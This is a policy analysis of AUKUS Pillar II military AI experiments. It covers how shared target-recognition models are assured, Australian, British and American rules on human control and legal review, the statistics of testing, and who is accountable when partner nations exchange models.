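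On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers announced AUKUS Pillar II's first "signature project", which is to develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027 (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Each country keeps its own vehicles, and the partners share what goes inside them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy*. Uses include guarding seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strike and clearing mines. In October the Australian ministers gave sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones as examples of payloads.

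The big difference from RAAIT is that Australia is buying vehicles that could carry these payloads. It is spending $1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Shark undersea vehicles for its Navy, out of up to $5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over the decade. The governments have not named an equivalent fleet of drones or ground vehicles that will run RAAIT's models. Still, the payloads' delivery date does not guarantee that they will arrive, and RAAIT also had a delivery date.

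Bryce Barros's brief for ASPI, published on 3 December 2026, addresses this gap between trials and equipment. Barros argues that successful experiments do not by themselves give users new capabilities, and that the results must inform decisions about what to develop, buy and field. He wants the partners to check first whether existing equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could solve a problem, and to experiment only on what remains. For a landing like the one at Shoalwater Bay, the three countries would work out how long their existing patrol aircraft, mines and artillery could delay the enemy, then test whether drones could make up the shortfall. He also warns that activity without results will make it harder to keep public trust in AUKUS while the submarines are still years away.

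Dean and Nason (2025) were harsher, calling AUKUS Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem" with little to show for almost four years of work. Abraham Denmark, who helped establish AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel found its priority areas too broad, according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. The United States Studies Centre's *Patience please AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress* contends that critics misjudge success by looking for a new product with an AUKUS label and overlooking the groundwork for later cooperation.

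The governments argue that experiments have several benefits that purchases cannot provide. Major General Hugh Meggitt, the head of ASCA, said that companies need access to realistic training environments to test and strengthen their products. Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued in US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) that working together would lower the cost of buying and maintaining equipment and training people to use it. The Australian Department of Defence adds that Maritime Big Play helps the partners develop common, open standards. This last argument seems the strongest. If each country bought its own swarm before the three had agreed on a data format, they could spend years making the swarms compatible. Only joint trials can test systems like the linked servers on Salisbury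 Plain.

The signature project also gives the governments some evidence that experiments lead to equipment, since the Australian ministers trace the new payloads to three years of tests at Maritime Big Play. But it also supports Barros's view, because the Navy was already buying vehicles to carry the payloads. RAAIT would need a similar customer in one of the armed forces, with a budget for drones that run the shared models.

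## The debate over assurance and ethics

Before an armed force could use drones that run RAAIT's models, someone would have to show that the models are safe and lawful. Engineers call this assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions where people will use it. Assurance is harder for RAAIT's models than for most equipment because they can change in the field and may come from another country.

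### DSTG's method for ethical AI

DSTG began working on the ethics of military AI before AUKUS. In mid-2019 it held a three-day workshop in Canberra with an Air Force innovation programme and a research centre for autonomous systems. The 104 attendees, from 45 organisations, posted short claims about what military AI should or should not do, with evidence for and against. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan et al., 2020) turned the results into a method for project teams. Defence released it in 2021.

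The method has five "facets", each built around a question: who is responsible for the AI (responsibility), how people control it (governance), what would justify relying on it (trust), how to use it lawfully (law), and how to record its actions (traceability). The facets contain 20 topics, some quite specific, such as protected symbols and surrender, which falls under law. A team building a target recognition model would need to ask whether the model can distinguish an army truck from one with a red cross on its side and, if not, who will check.

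The workshop's organisers also developed three tools. A checklist covers topics such as the military setting, the decisions the AI supports and how people work with it. A risk matrix records each ethical risk and what the team plans to do about it. For larger programmes above a certain threshold of ethical risk, the contractor writes a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan, which becomes part of the project's documents.

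The report offers non-binding advice and states that it does not represent an official position of Defence.

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) were the first to formally apply the method, in *Case Study*. They examined a hypothetical command system in which one person directs many uncrewed vehicles. They modelled it on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. At an exercise in 2018, a single operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, a job that would normally take about 68 people. The system also had a module that gave the operator nine steps, based on the laws of armed conflict, to follow before releasing a weapon.

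The study found that Defence had no adequate policy on who is accountable for decisions made by and with AI, on training the people who build and use it, or on managing its data. It also found that a slightly slower or less accurate algorithm may be more helpful than the best-performing one if it more closely follows how people are supposed to make the decision. These findings are useful, but the study was small, with only one full-time position for about three months, and Devitt was an author of both the method and its first test.

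No public document appears to show that anyone has applied the method to an AUKUS trial. Allied IMPACT was not an AUKUS trial, since the 2018 exercise took place three years before AUKUS was formed and included Canada, which is not a member. DSTG may have used the checklist internally, but none of the governments has mentioned it in describing the trials.

### Australia's 2026 policy

The Australian Department of Defence issued binding rules in March 2026 in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). The Australian government's general AI policy, in force since 2024, had excluded the defence portfolio. The settings cover every stage from research to disposal, so they apply to DSTG's scientists as well as to soldiers. The document does not cite DSTG's method, although the two overlap a good deal.

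Defence's use of AI must be lawful and follow a set of principles, including that AI is explainable and reliable. Controls must also be proportionate to the risk, so a program that drafts emails needs fewer checks than one that finds targets.

The settings also partly close the accountability gap that Gaetjens and colleagues found. Each AI system must have an "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for it at its current stage, and nobody can shift that accountability to the machine. When the system moves to another stage, for example from purchase into service, the officials must document who takes over and pass on information about its risks and limitations.

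The Accountable Officer also makes sure the system has an appropriate "control model", the way people and the AI work together. The examples range from direct human oversight to machines teaming with other machines. The settings describe human judgement as central but do not require a person to approve each strike.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether using them would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Under the settings, Defence staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether an AI weapon system needs such a review, and at which stages. It is not obvious whether RAAIT needs one, because the same recognition model can be used for both surveillance and strikes.

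On 25 March 2026, an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, criticised the policy as thin on detail. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls it "the right policy" but repeats the criticism about implementation. The criticism is fair on testing, because the settings require "robust Test and Evaluation" without giving an acceptable error rate, a minimum number of tests, or a rule on what to do after retraining.

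Defence does not seem to have replied directly. In August, officials told a Defence Connect podcast that experimental systems run on test ranges with physical limiters, while office systems stay in isolated environments until they pass vetting. That is a reasonable account of how to keep a trial safe, but it does not establish how well a model must perform before it leaves the range. The best argument for the policy is that no single error rate could suit both chatbots and weapons. If so, Defence needs a more detailed standard for target recognition, which it has not published.

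Other critics think the policy demands too much. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* is about electronic warfare systems that adapt to an opponent's signals as they operate. The policy requires people to be able to trace how a system's inputs lead to its outputs, which may be impossible for these systems. The article proposes judging officials by how rigorously they tested a system and arranged human supervision, not by whether they predicted its behaviour. It also warns that Australia's forces could become harder to combine with American ones as the US Army moves to continuous software updates. The article is not about RAAIT, but a model retrained in the field raises much the same problem.

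### What a clean test proves

Suppose a team tests a recognition model on 300 independent cases and it makes no errors. Its true error rate could still be above zero. A model with a 1% error rate has a 99% chance of getting each case right, so its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore have 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below about 1%.

Dividing three by the number of error-free tests gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. Thirty error-free tests give a limit of about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. A single error in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

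The 300 images count as 300 tests only if they are independent. If they came from six flights past the same tank, the team may have something closer to six tests, and six tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 40%.

The 1% limit also holds only for that model in those conditions. Three hundred tests without an error in an English summer are weak evidence of how the same model will perform in Queensland's wet season, and weaker still if an opponent is trying to fool it. A field update produces a different model. Most of its behaviour is probably unchanged, but engineers cannot tell which parts have changed just by inspecting its weights.

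Performance on the old targets is the easiest thing to retest. A computer can run the 300 stored images through the new model in minutes, which should show whether the model has lost any important capability. But if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes on those images, the results will no longer be a reliable guide to how it performs on others. The team therefore needs to reserve some images for a final check.

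New targets are harder to test because images of them are scarce. According to the American claim, a full update takes under ten hours. Collecting 300 independent views of a new vehicle in ten hours would mean finding one every two minutes, with no time left for training. A field team will probably have to accept far fewer views. It also needs images of things that look like the new target, because a model that has just learned to find an enemy vehicle may start marking tractors or friendly armour.

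Sharing models adds to the testing. If each of the three countries has one model and one type of drone, there are nine possible pairs, and a good result for one pair may not hold for another with a different camera. Operators also need to know what an update has changed. Someone who has learned to distrust the model's results for trucks, for example, should find out whether the update fixed the problem.

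Quick retraining can still be a good idea, because an old model that misses every example of a new enemy vehicle may be more dangerous than a new one that has passed 30 tests without error. Those 30 tests might be enough for surveillance, where an analyst will study the image anyway, but they would be poor grounds for a strike. Proportionate controls could therefore set a separate threshold for each use.

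Legal review poses a similar difficulty, because repeating it in full after every update would cancel most of the gain in speed. The problem goes well beyond AUKUS. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) takes it as already well known that battlefield technology is changing faster than militaries. Lawyers could instead review the retraining procedure in advance and set limits on it. A team could then add a new type of tank without further legal review if the model passed agreed tests, but would need that review before adding a new class of target or connecting the model to a weapon. The Australian settings seem to allow such an arrangement without requiring it.

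### Who answers for a partner's model

Suppose a British team retrains a model and an Australian drone runs it an hour later. Under Australia's policy settings, an Australian official is still accountable for its use. But the official did not see the training data and may not know which tests the British team skipped. Australia's rules on handing over documents cover only transfers between its own officers and cannot require a British laboratory to supply anything.

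The article on The Cove applies this problem to an individual soldier who has only seconds to authorise an attack recommended by a coalition partner's AI tool. According to the article, neither of the two main Australian doctrines, on targeting and on the law of armed conflict, specifies what standard applies in that situation.

In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which introduces a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic name AUKUS as a source of problems. They point to differences between the partners' laws and assurance standards, and to the question of how the partners divide responsibility.

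A written agreement could solve part of the problem. Each shared model could come with a list of its training conditions, test results and known failures, like the "model cards" that British scientists made before AUKUS. The country that trained the model would be responsible for the list's accuracy, and the country flying the drone would be responsible for staying within the limits it describes. It is unclear whether the unpublished rules for the swarms on Salisbury Plain covered responsibility for errors.

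### Three sets of national rules

Australia and Britain are parties to Additional Protocol I and must review new weapons under Article 36. The United States is not a party, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules. Each country decides for itself, so British approval of a model does not make it lawful for Australia to use. Separate reviews could slow the exchange of models more than any technical problem.

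The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need human involvement that suits the context. The ministry also wants its policy to "enable – rather than constrain" the delivery of AI. In November 2024 it added JSP 936, a directive on making AI dependable.

The Pentagon issued the main American rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this does not mean manual control. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage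 targets by itself. If a person selects the target, the weapon is only semi-autonomous.

By that definition, the simulated strike of 2024 was semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. The governments' description of the "AI officer" who oversaw the strike is too vague to be certain whether a person did.

The directive bans no type of weapon, as Lawfare points out, but requires an extra senior review for some of the more autonomous ones. That review may be very rare, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet required it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised the 2023 version for not defining the "appropriate" level of judgement and for letting senior officials waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed that version's added design constraints and review requirements but objected to some of its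 new definitions.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that speeds up the adoption of AI by national security agencies and revokes some earlier restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It ordered changes to the previous administration's guardrails that Freedberg (2026) called "sweeping" in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Tan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That period ended in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

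Some in Congress want firmer rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft does not specify what that judgement would involve. The House draft is more relevant to RAAIT. It would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A recognition model would probably fall under such guidelines even if a person made every final decision. Congress has also tightened oversight of the existing rules. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report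 any waivers of the directive to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The three countries' positions on human control are similar mainly because each lets officials decide how much human involvement suits the case. That flexibility makes joint trials easier, but a shared swarm needs a more exact rule on, for example, whether its operator must approve each target or only the search area.

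### How well the opposing arguments hold up

Officials' main reassurance is that people stay in charge. The officials on the Defence Connect podcast said that commanders make the final decisions, which is in line with Monro's view of AI as the expert's tool. They also said that users can trace the AI's options back to the source data. That would help a planner who has time to do so, but it would help less with a recognition model, which typically gives no reasons for its labels.

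Critics doubt that the operator's final say is worth much under pressure. If six drones together produce ten alerts a minute, a single operator has six seconds for each. The operator may also rely on the machine too much. If a model is right 95 times out of 100, an operator who always agrees with it will be right just as often and will work faster than a careful colleague, so agreeing soon becomes a habit. The five errors that the operator was there to catch then go through. *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, an April 2026 policy brief by Turillazzi for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, raises over-reliance as a concern for Australia's forces in general.

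The article on The Cove comes closest to applying the point about time to AUKUS, because its example involves a partner's tool. None of the governments has published how much time operators in the trials had to make decisions or how often they overruled a model. Both would be easy to measure, and planting a few false alarms would show whether operators were checking the model's output.

Mitt Regan of Georgetown University argues that the debate focuses too much on the last moments before an attack. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War*, 2026), he treats an AI weapon as a system of people, machines and institutional rules that interact at many stages. Assaad and colleagues similarly worry that AI changes which options commanders see. These arguments concern military AI in general, but they apply well to RAAIT. If a model never marks a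 vehicle, the officer at the end of the process cannot decide what to do about it. The arguments also suggest that people could exercise better control earlier, for instance when choosing the training data or agreeing on a swarm's rules before take-off.

Officials can also point to the red teaming at TORVICE, which is their best evidence from the trials themselves because it shows a willingness to look for failures. But the published attacks were on machines. A red team could also try to mislead the operators, for example with decoys that the model marks with high confidence, and nobody has reported such a test.

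The official case also includes shared standards, which Hing-Wah Kwok of DSTG has praised. These seem to be mostly technical. The partners also need a common standard of proof, so that a model the British call "tested" has passed tests the Australians would accept.

It would make sense to build assurance in during the experiments. *Responsible by Design*, a report by an international commission on military AI, argues for integrating legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, then head of the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, was one of the experts who shaped the report. By the report's standard, assurance should have started at Upavon, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

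The criticism about secrecy therefore applies directly to these trials. Turillazzi's brief calls for selective transparency, which seems a sensible compromise. The partners could publish how they decide whether a retrained model is fit to use but keep its weak points secret. Australia's policy lists parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General among the bodies that oversee Defence, and they could examine some of the withheld material on the public's behalf.

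The argument about escalation is much less specific to the trials. Turillazzi warns that opponents may misread what AI-enabled forces are doing. Turillazzi's article in The Strategist, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, urges Australia not to automate certain decisions and to say so publicly, much as the United States and China have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. The article still supports bringing AI into the armed forces. A report from the Australian National University (2025) addresses a more distant risk, that AI could displace human judgement in decisions to go to war and contribute to unintended escalation.

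RAAIT's drones and models operate far below the level of a decision to go to war. A more plausible danger is that a shared model misclassifies a civilian boat as a landing craft during a tense stand-off and someone fires on it. A public promise that people will make the final decision would lower that risk only if the crew had the time and information to notice the error.
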